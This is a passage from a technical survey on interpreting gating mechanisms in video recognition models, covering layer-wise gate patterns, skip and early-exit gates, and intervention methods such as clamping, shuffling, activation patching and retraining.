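None of the five versions tests whether the pattern matters. Testing this would require retraining the network with gates fixed at −1 in the lower five layers and 1 in the upper five, and again with the order reversed. If the first retrained network reached about 47% and the second did clearly worse, the pattern would matter. If both reached the same accuracy, the learned pattern would be one of several equally good solutions. Retraining a third network with one learned constant per layer would show whether the gates need to respond to the input.

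In the 2019 experiments, replacing tanh with a sigmoid lowered accuracy from 47.24% to 44.75%. A sigmoid gate can't be negative, so it rules out differencing, but that doesn't fully explain the drop. The version with every gate fixed at 1 has no negative gates either, and it did better than the sigmoid version. The starting point may be part of the reason. With zero weights, tanh gives a gate of 0 and leaves the pretrained image features intact, whereas a sigmoid gives 0.5 and averages neighbouring frames in all ten layers from the first training step. If both versions started with zero weights, the comparison mixes the effect of the sign with the effect of a worse start.

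Sudhakaran and colleagues also tested the trained Gate-Shift Module on reversed videos. Its accuracy fell from 47.24% to 15.38%, while TSN's did not change. This shows that the network uses the order of frames, but the test covers all ten layers at once. A negative gate exaggerates change whether the video plays forwards or backwards, so the layer averages might be almost the same for reversed videos even though the predictions are much less accurate. Recording the gates during this test would show whether they are.

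### One, five and ten modules

Another set of networks has modules only in the last block, in the last five blocks, or in all ten.

| Number of modules | Gate-Shift Module | Gate-Shift-Fuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17.25% | 17.25% |
| 1 | 22.7% | 31.9% |
| 5 | 43.13% | 45.24% |
| 10 | 47.24% | 48.44% |

The accuracy gains from adding Gate-Shift-Fuse modules also flatten in ResNet-50, a different image network. Accuracy rises from 17.22% without modules to 45.97% with four, 48.54% with eight and 50.17% with sixteen.

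In BN-Inception, the lower five modules add only 3.2 points to Gate-Shift-Fuse, but every network in the series already has modules at the top. A network with modules only in the lower five blocks might do nearly as well as one with modules only in the upper five, so the small gain doesn't show that change detection in the lower layers is unimportant.

Part of the flattening may come from temporal reach, the range of frames that can influence one frame's features. Lin and colleagues point out that each shift module widens this range by two frames, one on each side. One module therefore covers three of the eight frames, and five cover up to eleven time steps, enough for the middle four frames to receive features from the whole clip. The next five modules add almost no reach, so they can help only by further processing the exchanged features.

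The learned fusion weights matter most with few modules, adding 9.2 points with one module, 2.1 with five and 1.2 with ten. With several modules, later layers can presumably correct a poor balance between frames, but a single module in the last block has hardly any layers after it.

These smaller networks would also be a good test of the "detect first, aggregate later" account. In the one-module network, no earlier layer has exchanged information between frames, so the module at the top has to detect change itself. If its gates turn negative, the sign depends on a module's place in the sequence of temporal operations. If they stay positive, the sign is more likely due to something about the features in the last block.

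### Why gate values are hard to compare between layers

The features get spatially coarser with depth. In BN-Inception, the first of the ten blocks outputs 28 × 28 positions with 256 channels, and the last outputs 7 × 7 positions with 1,024 channels. For a picture 224 pixels wide, neighboring positions are 8 pixels apart in the first block and 32 in the last. A hand that moves 10 pixels crosses into another cell in the first block but may stay within one cell in the last, so the same movement can change the lower features a lot and the upper features only a little. Because the gate multiplies this change, the same gate value can have different effects in different layers.

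The number of gate values also differs across layers. With eight frames and two gates per position, the first block produces 12,544 values per clip and the last produces 784. This difference alone makes the histograms of lower layers smoother.

X_t can draw on more frames in deeper blocks. In the first block, it comes from frame t alone. By the sixth, it can contain information from five frames on either side, so averaging X_t with X_(t−1) there combines summaries of overlapping sets of frames rather than two single frames.

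Information can also bypass the gate. Three of the four branches in each BN-Inception block have no module, so even a gate fixed at 1 leaves current-frame features in the block's output. These ungated branches seem to be important, because putting modules in all four branches lowered accuracy from 47.24% to 43.5% for the Gate-Shift Module and from 48.44% to 46.55% for Gate-Shift-Fuse.

The best share of channels to send through the module differs between the two backbones. BN-Inception did best with all the channels of the chosen branch (48.44%, compared with 45.62% for an eighth of them), whereas ResNet-50 did best with a quarter (50.17%, compared with 47.63% for all of them). Sudhakaran and colleagues suggest that shifting all the channels harms ResNet's ability to process single frames, while Inception's other branches preserve it. ResNet-50 has no such parallel branches, although a shortcut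 carries each block's input around the gated path.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Kinetics, using networks without gates. Shifting most or all of the channels in the main path made the network 2.6 points less accurate than one with no shift. But shifting all of the channels inside the residual branch, where the shortcut keeps the original features, still made it more accurate than the network with no shift.

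A fairer comparison would measure how much the module changes its own input. For a steady gate with plain summation, this is

|g| × ‖X_t − X_(t−1)‖ / ‖X_t‖

Suppose the gate in a lower layer is −0.3 and neighbouring frames differ by 50% of the features' norm. The module then changes its input by 15%. If the gate in an upper layer is 0.6 and neighbouring frames differ by 10%, the change is 6%, although the gate is twice as strong. For Gate-Shift-Fuse, the equivalent figure is the neighbouring frame's share of the output, computed from the norms of the two parts after fusion. Multiplying either figure by the gated branch's share of the whole block's output would account for the other branches.

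### The same gate in different layers

In Gate-Shift-Fuse, each layer has its own gates. *NoiseGate* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot-control model in which one value reaches every layer. The model generates future video frames and the robot's actions together, starting from noise and removing it in steps. A small network controls how quickly the model removes noise from each future frame. The remaining noise acts as a gate, because a noisier frame gives less reliable information to the part that generates the actions.

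Huang and colleagues measured the action part's attention to each video frame. As noise increases, attention falls in layers 0–9 and 20–29 but barely changes in layers 10–19. They suggest that the action part uses video features most directly in the early and late layers, while the middle layers no longer distinguish much between video and action. The same gate value can therefore have different effects at different depths.

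The measurement combines values from different stages of noise removal, so part of the decline could reflect how attention changes from stage to stage. Comparing frames with different noise levels at the same stage would rule this out.

### Layers in recent video transformers

Recent research on depth in video transformers mostly changes the input and measures each layer's response, without recording gates. Ponbagavathi, Seibold and Roitberg (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Equal in Image-to-Video Transfer*, altered each clip in two ways. Spatial changes, such as blur and colour shifts, kept the frame order. Temporal changes, such as reversing or dropping frames, kept the appearance of the frames that remained. For each layer they computed

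R = T / (T + S)

where T is the layer's response to the temporal changes and S its response to the spatial ones, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the layers of the model. They used 500 clips for each combination of model and dataset.

R rose with depth in all four model families. The rise was gradual in models trained on video alone. In models trained on video and text, R fell in the first few layers before recovering. These results do not necessarily conflict with the account of Gate-Shift-Fuse, where temporal processing starts at the bottom, because R measures something else. Each response compares a layer's average over all patches before and after the change. If that average also runs over frames, reversing the clip would hardly affect it in a network that processes every frame separately. The response could then grow only as layers mix information between frames, so a low R at the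 bottom may mean that little mixing has accumulated, even if the lower layers do temporal work.

Ponbagavathi and colleagues supported the profile with a training experiment. They added small trainable adapters to a frozen image transformer, with frame-by-frame adapters in the lower layers and temporal adapters in the upper ones. In the best case, accuracy on HRI-30, a dataset of human–robot interaction, rose from 80.5% with temporal adapters in every layer to 92.3% with this arrangement. Most of the other gains were smaller, and accuracy fell in two of the 24 comparisons, by 1.1 and 1.5 points.

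In BN-Inception, by contrast, adding temporal modules to the lower layers helped. This may be because Sudhakaran and colleagues trained the whole network, so every layer could adapt to the exchanged features, whereas the transformer's own weights were frozen.

Other measures vary differently across layers. *Before It Fades* (2026) compares the internal activations of three video-language models for 50 clips and their reversed copies. The difference rises to a peak, then falls to about its starting level or below by the last layers. The paper divides the difference by the size of the activations, because activations grow with depth and would otherwise make later layers look more sensitive. Gate contributions need to be divided by activation size for the same reason.

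*Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) counts the individual features in a layer that track properties of movement, such as speed and direction. In fine-tuned VideoMAE, their share rises from 66% in layer 2 to 92% in the final layer. In V-JEPA2, it is 84% in layer 11 but only 29% in the final layer. The paper speculates that V-JEPA2's later layers represent time in a more structured way. If so, the information could be spread over combinations of features, which a count of single features would miss. Even within one kind of architecture, the pattern across layers depends on how the model was trained and what the researcher counts.

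### Layers in state-space models

In state-space models, the value to compare across layers is the step length Δ. A high Δ favours the current input. Layer-by-layer records of Δ seem scarce for video models. *State Space Prompting via Gathering and Spreading Spatio-Temporal Information for Video Understanding* plots it only for VideoMamba's last layer, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of sequence.

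*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) maps Δ by layer for sequences that repeat at regular intervals. In the early layers, Δ rises and falls with the repetition, but its overall size changes little. In deeper layers, Δ gets larger, especially when the sequence takes longer to repeat. The paper interprets this as deeper layers letting in more of the current input.

The fraction of the old state that survives a step, exp(ΔA), depends on the learned constant A as well as on Δ, so Δ alone doesn't show how fast a layer forgets. The fraction is 0.61 both when Δ = 0.5 and A = −1 and when Δ = 1 and A = −0.5. A deeper layer can therefore have twice the Δ of an earlier one and forget at the same rate. Comparing exp(ΔA) between layers avoids this problem, although it still has to be calculated separately for each state entry within a layer.

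The current input also changes with depth. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) explains that each block's output becomes the next block's input, and each round of mixing adds context to it. A high Δ in a late layer therefore favours a vector that already contains information from earlier steps, so in a video model it would be wrong to interpret such a value as a sign that the layer ignores the past.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that the variation over time in Mamba's activations is high in early layers, then drops sharply and gradually increases in later layers, and attributes the drop to selective gating. This variation is only indirect evidence about the gate because it also depends on the input, the decay constants and the readout.

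Apparent differences between layers can depend on how gate values are averaged. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) tests whether Δ in different layers specialises in rising, falling or flat markets, using η², the share of the variation in Δ that the market type explains. Averaging Δ over channels before computing η² gives values between 0.061 and 0.169, depending on the layer. Computing η² for each channel and then averaging gives about 0.03 in every layer. The first method gives higher values because it cancels much of the noise in individual channels. With either method the effect is small and shows no specialisation by layer, and the paper withdraws its claim of a gate hierarchy.

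## Reading gates that skip frames or stop early

The gates discussed so far scale or mix signals that the network has already computed. A skip gate controls whether the network computes a signal at all, usually to save time and energy. Its outputs are easy to record because each frame, channel or stage is either on or off. But training also penalizes the computation that the gate switches on, so a skip can reflect how much computation it saves as much as the content of the video.

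### How training adjusts a yes-or-no decision

Training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error. Suppose a gate opens whenever its score is above 0. Raising the score from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the gate open and doesn't affect the output, so the gate gets no training signal.

One solution is the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. The network adds random noise to the score a and opens the gate if the sum is above 0. The noise follows a logistic distribution (the difference between two Gumbel variables), which makes the gate open with probability σ(a). To get a training signal, the network uses a smooth version of the decision:

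soft gate = σ((a + noise) / τ)

With a score of a = 1, the gate opens 73% of the time. If the noise is −1.5, the hard gate is 0, while the soft gate is 0.38 at temperature τ = 1 and 0.007 at τ = 0.1. The soft gate changes slightly whenever the score does, so training can adjust the score.

A gate with more than two options uses a softmax instead of a sigmoid. *AR-Net* (2020) uses one to choose a resolution for each frame or skip the frame. *VideoCompressa* (2025) scores all the frames of a video together. During training, each "selected" frame is a blend of all the frames, weighted by the softmax output, so even a frame with a low score contributes a little.

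Reinforcement learning is the other common solution. The network samples a decision, acts on it and receives a reward. Training then makes decisions that earn higher rewards more probable, so no gradient has to pass through the decision.

### The price of opening a gate

A classifier usually does better with more frames, so training only for accuracy does little to make a gate close. Hussein, Jain and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2020) point out in *TimeGate* that their gate tends to select every segment of a video unless training also penalises the number of open gates.

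Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Focus for Efficient Video Recognition*, state the price explicitly. In their AdaFocus+ model, a small network processes every frame, and a recurrent unit picks the most useful patch of the picture. A second recurrent unit outputs the probability that a large network should process this patch. Reinforcement learning trains this gate with the following reward for opening:

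reward = confidence gain − λP²

The confidence gain is how much the large network's features raise the probability of the correct label, given the decisions on earlier frames. P is the width of the patch in pixels, so P² represents the amount of computation. A closed gate scores 0.

Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.000001. The penalty for processing a patch 160 pixels wide is then 0.026, so opening the gate is worthwhile only if it raises confidence by more than about 2.6 percentage points. For a patch 96 pixels wide, the threshold is 0.9 points. A frame that adds 2 points with either patch size is therefore worth processing with the small patch but not with the large one.

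At test time, the gate opens when its probability exceeds a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set to let through 90%, 70% or 50% of all frames. This means they chose the overall skip rate, so it isn't a finding about the videos. The gate's ranking of the frames is the informative part, so recordings should include its probabilities as well as its decisions.

On Mini-Kinetics, a 200-class subset of Kinetics, the gate cut the computation per video from 38.6 to 20.3 billion operations, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 71.7%. On average, the skipped patches added little information that the network didn't already have.

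### Stopping once the evidence is sufficient

*Gated-ViGAT* (Gkalelis, Daskalakis and Mezaris, 2023) uses gates to decide when to stop adding frames. An image transformer first computes features for every sampled frame. A second stage, which takes much more computation, then detects objects in a few selected frames and computes features for each object. For short clips, five gates evaluate the evidence after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 frames. If a gate's value is above 0.5, the network stops adding frames, so an open gate here means less computation.

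Gkalelis and colleagues train these gates without sampling or rewards by computing the right answer for each gate in advance. They run the trained classifier on the frames so far and measure its loss, which is −log(p), where p is the probability of the correct label. Gate number s should open if the loss is at most β × e^(s/2), where β is a constant. This limit is 7.4 times as high at the fifth gate as at the first. If β were 0.1, the first gate should open when p is at least 0.85 and the fifth when p is at least 0.30, so a late exit doesn't necessarily mean that the evidence became strong.

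The table shows where the test clips of their version of MiniKinetics left the process.

| Frames used | Clips | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 179 | 84.9% |
| 4 | 686 | 83.0% |
| 6 | 1,199 | 81.1% |
| 8 | 458 | 84.9% |
| 10 | 2,477 | 80.7% |

Half of the clips reached the last gate, where the model must output a prediction regardless of the gate's value. Accuracy hardly depended on where a clip exited, so an early exit is weak evidence that the clip was easy. Exit and accuracy are much more strongly linked on ActivityNet, a set of longer videos covering 200 activities, where mean average precision fell from 99.8% for videos that exited at the first gate to 71.6% for those that reached the last.

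### What a skip rules out

A computation that the network skips can't affect its prediction. Reading a mixing gate never gives this much certainty, since even a gate value of 0.01 can let a large signal through. However, even if the network skips a computation on a frame, that frame may still affect the output by another route.

In AdaFocus+, the classifier receives the small network's features for every frame, with zeros in place of the large network's features for frames the gate skips. In the version without a skip gate, passing the small network's features to the classifier raised mean average precision on ActivityNet from 73.4% to 75.0% with patches 128 pixels wide. These features also update the recurrent units, so a skipped frame can change which later frames the gate skips.

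Gated-ViGAT similarly passes the transformer features of all frames to the classifier. Using ten randomly chosen frames per video on ActivityNet, Gkalelis and colleagues measured a precision of 83.0% when the whole model used only those ten, and 85.4% when the transformer features of all 120 sampled frames were available. Frames that the object detector never processed thus added 2.4 percentage points.

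TimeGate's classifier receives nothing from the small network, but an attention layer compares each segment with all the others before the gates select which to keep. A skipped segment can therefore affect the prediction by changing which other segments the gates keep.

The guarantee also depends on the gate's depth. *Train What You Run* (Kubaty, Saladkou and colleagues, 2026) removes patches from VideoMamba after its 6th, 12th and 18th blocks. A patch removed after the 18th block has already influenced other patches in earlier blocks, so the guarantee applies only to later blocks.

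### A removed frame changes its neighbours

Removing a frame discards its content and makes its neighbors adjacent, so the output can differ from what the network would produce if it replaced the frame with zeros. Suppose a filter subtracts the previous frame's value from the current one, and three frames have the values 2, 5 and 6. At the third frame, the filter gives 6 − 5 = 1. If the network removes the second frame, the result is 6 − 2 = 4. If it replaces the second frame with zeros, the result is 6 − 0 = 6.

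Kubaty and colleagues show that how training represents a skipped frame affects what a gate learns. They trained selectors to keep 2 of 10 frames from ActivityNet videos, then tested them with the other 8 removed. A selector trained with zeros in place of skipped frames reached a mean average precision of 60.5%, slightly below the 61.8% for evenly spaced frames. With the same architecture and classifier, a training method that accounts for the new neighbours created by removing frames reached 69.9%. Reinforcement learning on shortened clips reached 69.5%, so the choice between gradients and rewards mattered much less here than how training represented a skip.

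A researcher who uses the first selector's choices to identify the important frames would be relying on a selection that performs worse than evenly spaced frames.

### Channels: compute, reuse or skip

*AdaFuse* (2021) chooses, for each channel at each frame, whether to compute the channel from the current frame, reuse the previous frame's version, or skip it and fill in zeros. Training uses the Gumbel-softmax relaxation and a penalty on computation.

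A channel marked "skip" may still affect the prediction, because the network has to compute it if the next frame reuses it. Suppose a channel would have the value 5 at frame 1 and 3 at frame 2, and the decisions are "skip" and "reuse". The outputs are 0 and 5, so frame 1's value appears in frame 2's features. A researcher therefore has to check the next frame's decision to tell whether a skipped channel is absent.

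"Reuse" is also ambiguous because the channel's value may or may not have changed between frames. If the value is 5 at both frames, reusing it gives the same result as recomputing it, with less computation. If it was 5 at the earlier frame and would be 3 at the current one, reuse carries old content into the current frame. An analysis can distinguish the two cases by computing both the reused and current values, even though the deployed network wouldn't.

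*AdaFuse* reports the decisions by dataset and by network block, but not by action class, so it can't show whether some actions lead to more reuse than others. Early blocks skip more channels, and later blocks compute or reuse more. The content of the features is only one possible explanation for this, as it is for the layer pattern in Gate-Shift-Fuse. In ResNet-50, a layer of 3 × 3 filters takes about as much computation in the first stage, with 64 channels on a 56 × 56 grid, as in the last, with 512 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. Each channel therefore takes eight times as much computation in the first stage, so a penalty on computation favours skipping channels there, whatever the video shows. Raising the penalty in *AdaFuse* also raises the skip rate.

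### Skipped frames can be informative

Suppose a video contains two nearly identical frames that both show the action clearly. Before it processes either frame, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.50. Processing one frame with the large network raises this to 0.80, and processing both raises it to 0.81. The table shows the AdaFocus+ reward for patches 160 pixels wide at three values of λ.

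| λ | Price | Reward for the first frame | Reward for the second, if the first is open | Frames worth keeping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0000001 | 0.003 | 0.297 | 0.007 | Both |
| 0.000001 | 0.026 | 0.274 | −0.016 | First |
| 0.00002 | 0.512 | −0.212 | −0.502 | Neither |

The rows use the same frames and differ only in the penalty for using a frame. In the middle row, the best policy keeps the first frame and skips the second, although the second would have raised the probability just as much on its own. It keeps the first because training discounts each frame's reward to 0.7 times the weight of the previous frame's, so waiting for the second would yield only 0.19. Shapley values, which average a frame's gain over every order in which the frames could arrive, would credit each frame with 0.155.

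Gated-ViGAT uses a rule to apply a similar principle. It first picks the frame with the highest importance score, then multiplies every other frame's score by the frame's dissimilarity to the first pick. An exact copy of the first pick has a dissimilarity of 0, so its score drops to 0 regardless of its importance.

This rule changes which frames the model selects but has little effect on accuracy. In one sailing video, ranking by importance alone selected four similar views of the boat, while the full rule selected frames showing the sailor and the boat from different angles. With ten frames per video on ActivityNet, mean average precision was 86.6% for importance alone and 86.7% for the full rule.

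### Kept frames can go unused

An open gate lets the large network process a frame, but the result may still not affect the classifier's output. TimeGate's classifier takes the maximum of each feature over the kept segments just before its final layer. If three kept segments have the features (0.9, 0.2), (0.4, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.1), the maximum is (0.9, 0.8), and removing the third segment would not change it. A researcher can find such segments by recording which segment supplies each maximum.

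Kubaty and colleagues compare three ways of selecting 196 of the 1,568 patches in a clip of someone turning a cartwheel. Their own method keeps patches around the person, a selector trained with zeros often keeps runs of neighbouring patches, and a rule based on the length of each patch's vector keeps many patches of sky. All three selections lead to the correct classification. The selection alone doesn't show whether the sky patches served as a cue or contributed nothing.

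### What a skip rate by activity shows

Hussein and colleagues tested whether a gate should use only the segment itself or also the rest of the video when selecting segments. A segment in which someone takes food from a cupboard is relevant to cooking but not to washing dishes. They used Breakfast, a set of 1,712 videos in which people prepare one of ten breakfasts, and selected 16 segments per video for a separately trained 3D network. Accuracy was 80.7% when the gate used each segment alone and 85.2% when it also used the rest of the video.

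The gate without context kept a similar share of segments for every breakfast activity, while the share kept by the gate with context varied much more. The second gate's decisions therefore depend on something related to the activity, but this may be redundancy rather than relevance. The model takes the same number of samples from every video, so samples from a quick activity are closer together and look more alike, and a gate might keep fewer of them because they repeat each other.

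The shares also depend on the classifier. When Hussein and colleagues trained the gate jointly with different classifiers, two 3D networks produced similar trends for 8 of the 10 breakfasts, but a 3D network and an image network did so for only 3. A skip rate therefore describes a gate paired with a particular classifier, and researchers need to measure it again if they change the classifier.

### Which decisions survive retraining

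A researcher can separate the effect of the compute penalty from the effect of the clip's content by retraining the network under several penalties and comparing the decisions on the same held-out clips. Moving the threshold of a single trained gate isn't enough. In AdaFocus+, for example, every frame in the top 50% is also in the top 70%, even if the ranking is random.

The overlap between the frames two gates keep should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If one gate keeps 4 of 16 frames and another keeps 12, random selections overlap by 4 × 12 / 16 = 3 frames on average, so an overlap of 3 is no evidence that the gates agree. If each gate keeps 8 frames, the chance level is 4, and a typical overlap of 7 would be far above it. Retraining a gate several times with the same penalty but different random starting weights shows how much its decisions vary from run to run.

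If two frames are nearly identical, one network may keep the first and another the second. A frame-by-frame comparison counts this as a disagreement, although both networks kept the same content. One can avoid this by grouping frames with very similar features and counting a group as kept if the gate keeps any frame in it.

A decision can also persist for reasons unrelated to the clip's content. For simple activities such as making coffee, TimeGate selects segments mostly from the middle of the video. A gate that always selected mostly middle segments would pass the retraining check under every penalty. Comparing one network's decisions on a clip with another network's decisions on a different clip shows how much of the overlap comes from position alone.

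## Changing a gate to test whether it matters

Recording a gate's values shows how they vary with the video, but a researcher has to change the gate to find out whether other values would have led to a different prediction. The main options, from least to most computation, are to hold the gate at a fixed value, shuffle its values over time, copy in values from another video, or retrain the network without the gate.

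The mixing gate o = g ⊙ h + (1 − g) ⊙ e combines the history h with the current frame e. If g is high at one moment, a researcher might conclude that the model relied on history there. This conclusion combines two claims, that the prediction needed the history and that the prediction depended on the gate being high at that moment. An experiment can refute one claim without refuting the other.

### Clamping

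Clamping takes one extra run of the trained model for each value tested.

- **At 0**, the output is e alone. If the prediction stays the same, it didn't need the history branch, which counts against both claims.
- **At 1**, the output is h alone. If the prediction survives, history was enough to produce it. If it fails, the model may still have relied on history and needed the current frame as well.
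- **At its average**, the gate keeps its usual balance but stops varying. If the prediction survives, the gate's height at that moment made no difference, which counts against the second claim only.

Replacing a gate's value with its average over one clip removes the differences between moments in that clip, and using the average over the whole dataset also removes the differences between clips. If the gate has many channels, each channel needs its own average.

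The right way to clamp a gate depends on the model's equations. In a GRU, removing the past requires clamping both the update gate at 1 and the reset gate at 0. In Action-Guided Attention, clamping the gate at every frame also changes the stored predictions, which changes the history vector. Clamping the gate only at the last frame avoids this.

### Shuffling over time

Shuffling a gate's values over time changes only when they occur, whereas averaging them can produce a value the gate almost never takes, such as 0.5 for a gate that flips between 0.1 and 0.9. The researcher records the gate's values for a clip, then runs the clip again with the gate's time steps in random order, keeping all the channels of a step together. If accuracy stays about the same over many shuffles, the gate's timing doesn't matter, and a claim about one particular moment loses its support.

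If a gate hardly varies within a clip, shuffling its values changes almost nothing, so the resulting accuracy is weak evidence of whether the gate matters. Studies should therefore report the average change in gate value alongside the accuracy.

### Transplanting from another video

Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, so that the effect reflects only that difference. For a gate, the pair could be two kitchen clips that end on the same empty worktop, one in which the cook has just washed a plate and one in which the cook has taken out a pan.

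Transplanting g copies only a weighting and leaves the recipient clip's own history vector, h, in place, so it makes sense to transplant h separately. If copying h switches the prediction to that of the source clip and copying g doesn't, the prediction depended on the content of the history and not on the difference between the two gates.

The direction of copying also affects what the experiment tests. Copying a gate value into a clip where the model predicts correctly tests whether the original value was necessary for that prediction. Copying the original value into a clip where the model fails tests whether it is sufficient for a correct one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

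Transplanting an activation can change a network's output at one layer even if it has no effect at another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in an image transformer trained to count objects, transplanting an object's activation changed the count to match the source image only when done in the final layers.

### Retraining without the gate

Retraining tests whether a network of this kind can reach the same accuracy without the gate. The fixed-gate versions of Gate-Shift-Fuse and the gateless version of Action-Guided Attention are tests of this sort. Equal accuracy would show that the task doesn't require the gate, but not that the original network didn't use it, because the retrained network has different weights and may have learned another solution. Retraining is therefore the least informative of these tests about a particular prediction. It also takes the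 most compute, and it needs several random seeds because two runs of the same design rarely reach the same accuracy.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a model with a mixing gate classifies 1,000 test clips. Its gate stays between 0.5 and 0.7 and averages 0.6. The lead is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, before softmax.

| Intervention | Accuracy | Average lead |
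| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.0% | 2.1 |
| Gate held at its average | 69.4% | 2.0 |
| Gate shuffled over time | 69.5% | 2.0 |
| Gate held at 0 | 48.0% | 0.5 |
| Gate untouched, history vector from another clip | 51.0% | 0.7 |

To see why the two clamps differ so much, split the history term into an average part and a deviation:

g h = 0.6 h + (g − 0.6) h

Holding the gate at its average of 0.6 removes only its deviation from that average, while holding it at 0 removes both the average and the deviation. At a frame where the gate is 0.7, the first removes 0.1 h and the second removes 0.7 h. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction for attention heads in language models.

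The history branch matters in this model, but accuracy is almost the same when its gate doesn't vary from moment to moment. A caption saying that the model "turned to its memory" when the gate rose from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore be wrong, even if the plot showed the rise accurately.

This conclusion needs two checks. First, a loss of 0.6 points means that the model classifies 6 fewer clips correctly overall. It could have lost 6 and gained none, or lost 46 and gained 40, and in the second case the variation does affect individual predictions. Counting the changed predictions distinguishes the two cases. Second, a gate of 0 is outside the range the model has used, so part of the 22-point drop could be a reaction to an unfamiliar mixture. But accuracy still falls by 19 points in the last row of the table, where the gate keeps its normal values. Most of the damage therefore probably comes from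 losing the right history, although a wrong history can also mislead the model.

### Choosing the replacement value

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most internal signals, because nothing makes it neutral for the network. The alternatives it lists include the signal's average, its value on another input (resampling) and the constant that harms the model's performance least. Gates are a partial exception, because a gate value of 0 means the branch is shut.

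The choice of replacement values can decide the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) keeps a small set of a transformer's components and replaces everything else. The original prediction survives in 33% of cases when the replacements are zeros, but in only 3% when they are values from other inputs. Zeros preserve the prediction more often because they also remove the components that counted against it.

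Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. Take two paired inputs. Let m be the midpoint of the component's two values, and let Δ be the partner's value minus the original's. A replacement value v is then a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The original value has a dose of 1, the partner's value −1 and the midpoint 0. Suppose a gate is 0.7 in one clip and 0.5 in its partner. Then m = 0.6 and Δ = −0.2, so clamping the gate at 0 is a dose of −6, far outside the range of the pair's values. If the partner's value is 0.1 instead, the same clamp is a dose of −1.33, only slightly beyond the partner's value. Setting a gate to zero can therefore be a drastic change, as in the first case, or a fairly ordinary one, as in the second.

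Ahmad and colleagues found that, in four language models judging whether statements were true, the contributions of many later components changed almost linearly between doses of 1 and −1, then levelled off. Clamping a gate at a single value can't show where its effect levels off, so it is better to sweep the clamp through the gate's recorded range in small steps and mark 0 and 1 as extremes. If accuracy collapses only below the lowest value the gate takes, the collapse may have little to do with normal operation.

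Resampled gate values should come from real clips. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared adding random noise to key words with swapping those words for similar ones. In tests of factual recall, the peak effect across layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping because it keeps the input familiar to the model.

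A gate's average value depends on which frames are used to compute it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave this reference distribution implicit, along with the replacement value and the metric. Suppose a gate is 0.8 in background frames and 0.4 during actions, in a dataset where 71% of frames are background, as in THUMOS-14. The overall average is 0.68. Clamping the gate to that average moves it by 0.12 in background frames and 0.28 during actions, so the test disturbs the gate more in the frames that carry labels.

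### Choosing the metric

Accuracy changes only when the top class changes, so it misses an intervention that halves the model's lead without reversing it. Probability is also an uneven measure. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a class's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. Like Zhang and Nanda, they prefer the difference between two classes' scores before softmax, which is the lead in the worked example.

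*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) describes an experiment on a video transformer trained on Kinetics. The experiment sets to zero the 10% of patches that contribute most to the label "bowling". In a clip where the ball rolls into the gutter, the bowling score drops by only 0.02. But the score for "throwing ball", the nearest rival, rises by 0.26, so bowling's lead shrinks by 0.27, from 10.14 to 9.87. This effect is still small, but it is about 17 times as large as the drop in the bowling score.

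Damage that pushes all scores towards each other also shrinks the lead of one score over another, which can look like a specific effect. Researchers should therefore report both scores as well as the difference between them.

### Features the network has never seen

An intervention can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common interventions push internal features outside their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers, while others activate computation that is inactive on real inputs.

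Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can tell the two cases apart. In four language models, they planted extra pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, so they always knew when an intervention had succeeded through a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of how far a changed feature vector lies from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying these false successes.

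A check further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each later unit to the range it has in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check detected most pathways that drove single units out of range, but it was unreliable when every unit stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range units. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one kind of optimised intervention did, on one task.

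The same check applies to a clamped gate. If accuracy falls after the gate is clamped at 0 and many units in the classifier leave their usual range, the drop may reflect input unlike what the classifier normally receives, as well as missing information from earlier frames.

### Other parts compensate

A trained network can compensate for part of the damage from removing a component, without any retraining. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a language model in which later components made up for about 70% of a removed component's effect. If a video network compensated to the same degree, removing a gate that contributed 1.0 to the lead would reduce the lead by only 0.3.

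Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components already counteract the removed signal in the intact network, and counteract it less when it weakens, rather than switching on in response to the damage. Of the 81 components they examined downstream of the removed signal, 52 behaved this way and 16 reinforced the signal. Under either explanation, a small drop after clamping is weak evidence that a gate is unimportant.

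A network retrained without the gate can compensate far more than one whose gate is clamped, because every weight can adapt. If clamping the gate hurts performance but retraining without it doesn't, the trained network used the gate, but a new network can perform as well without it.

### Gates that act together

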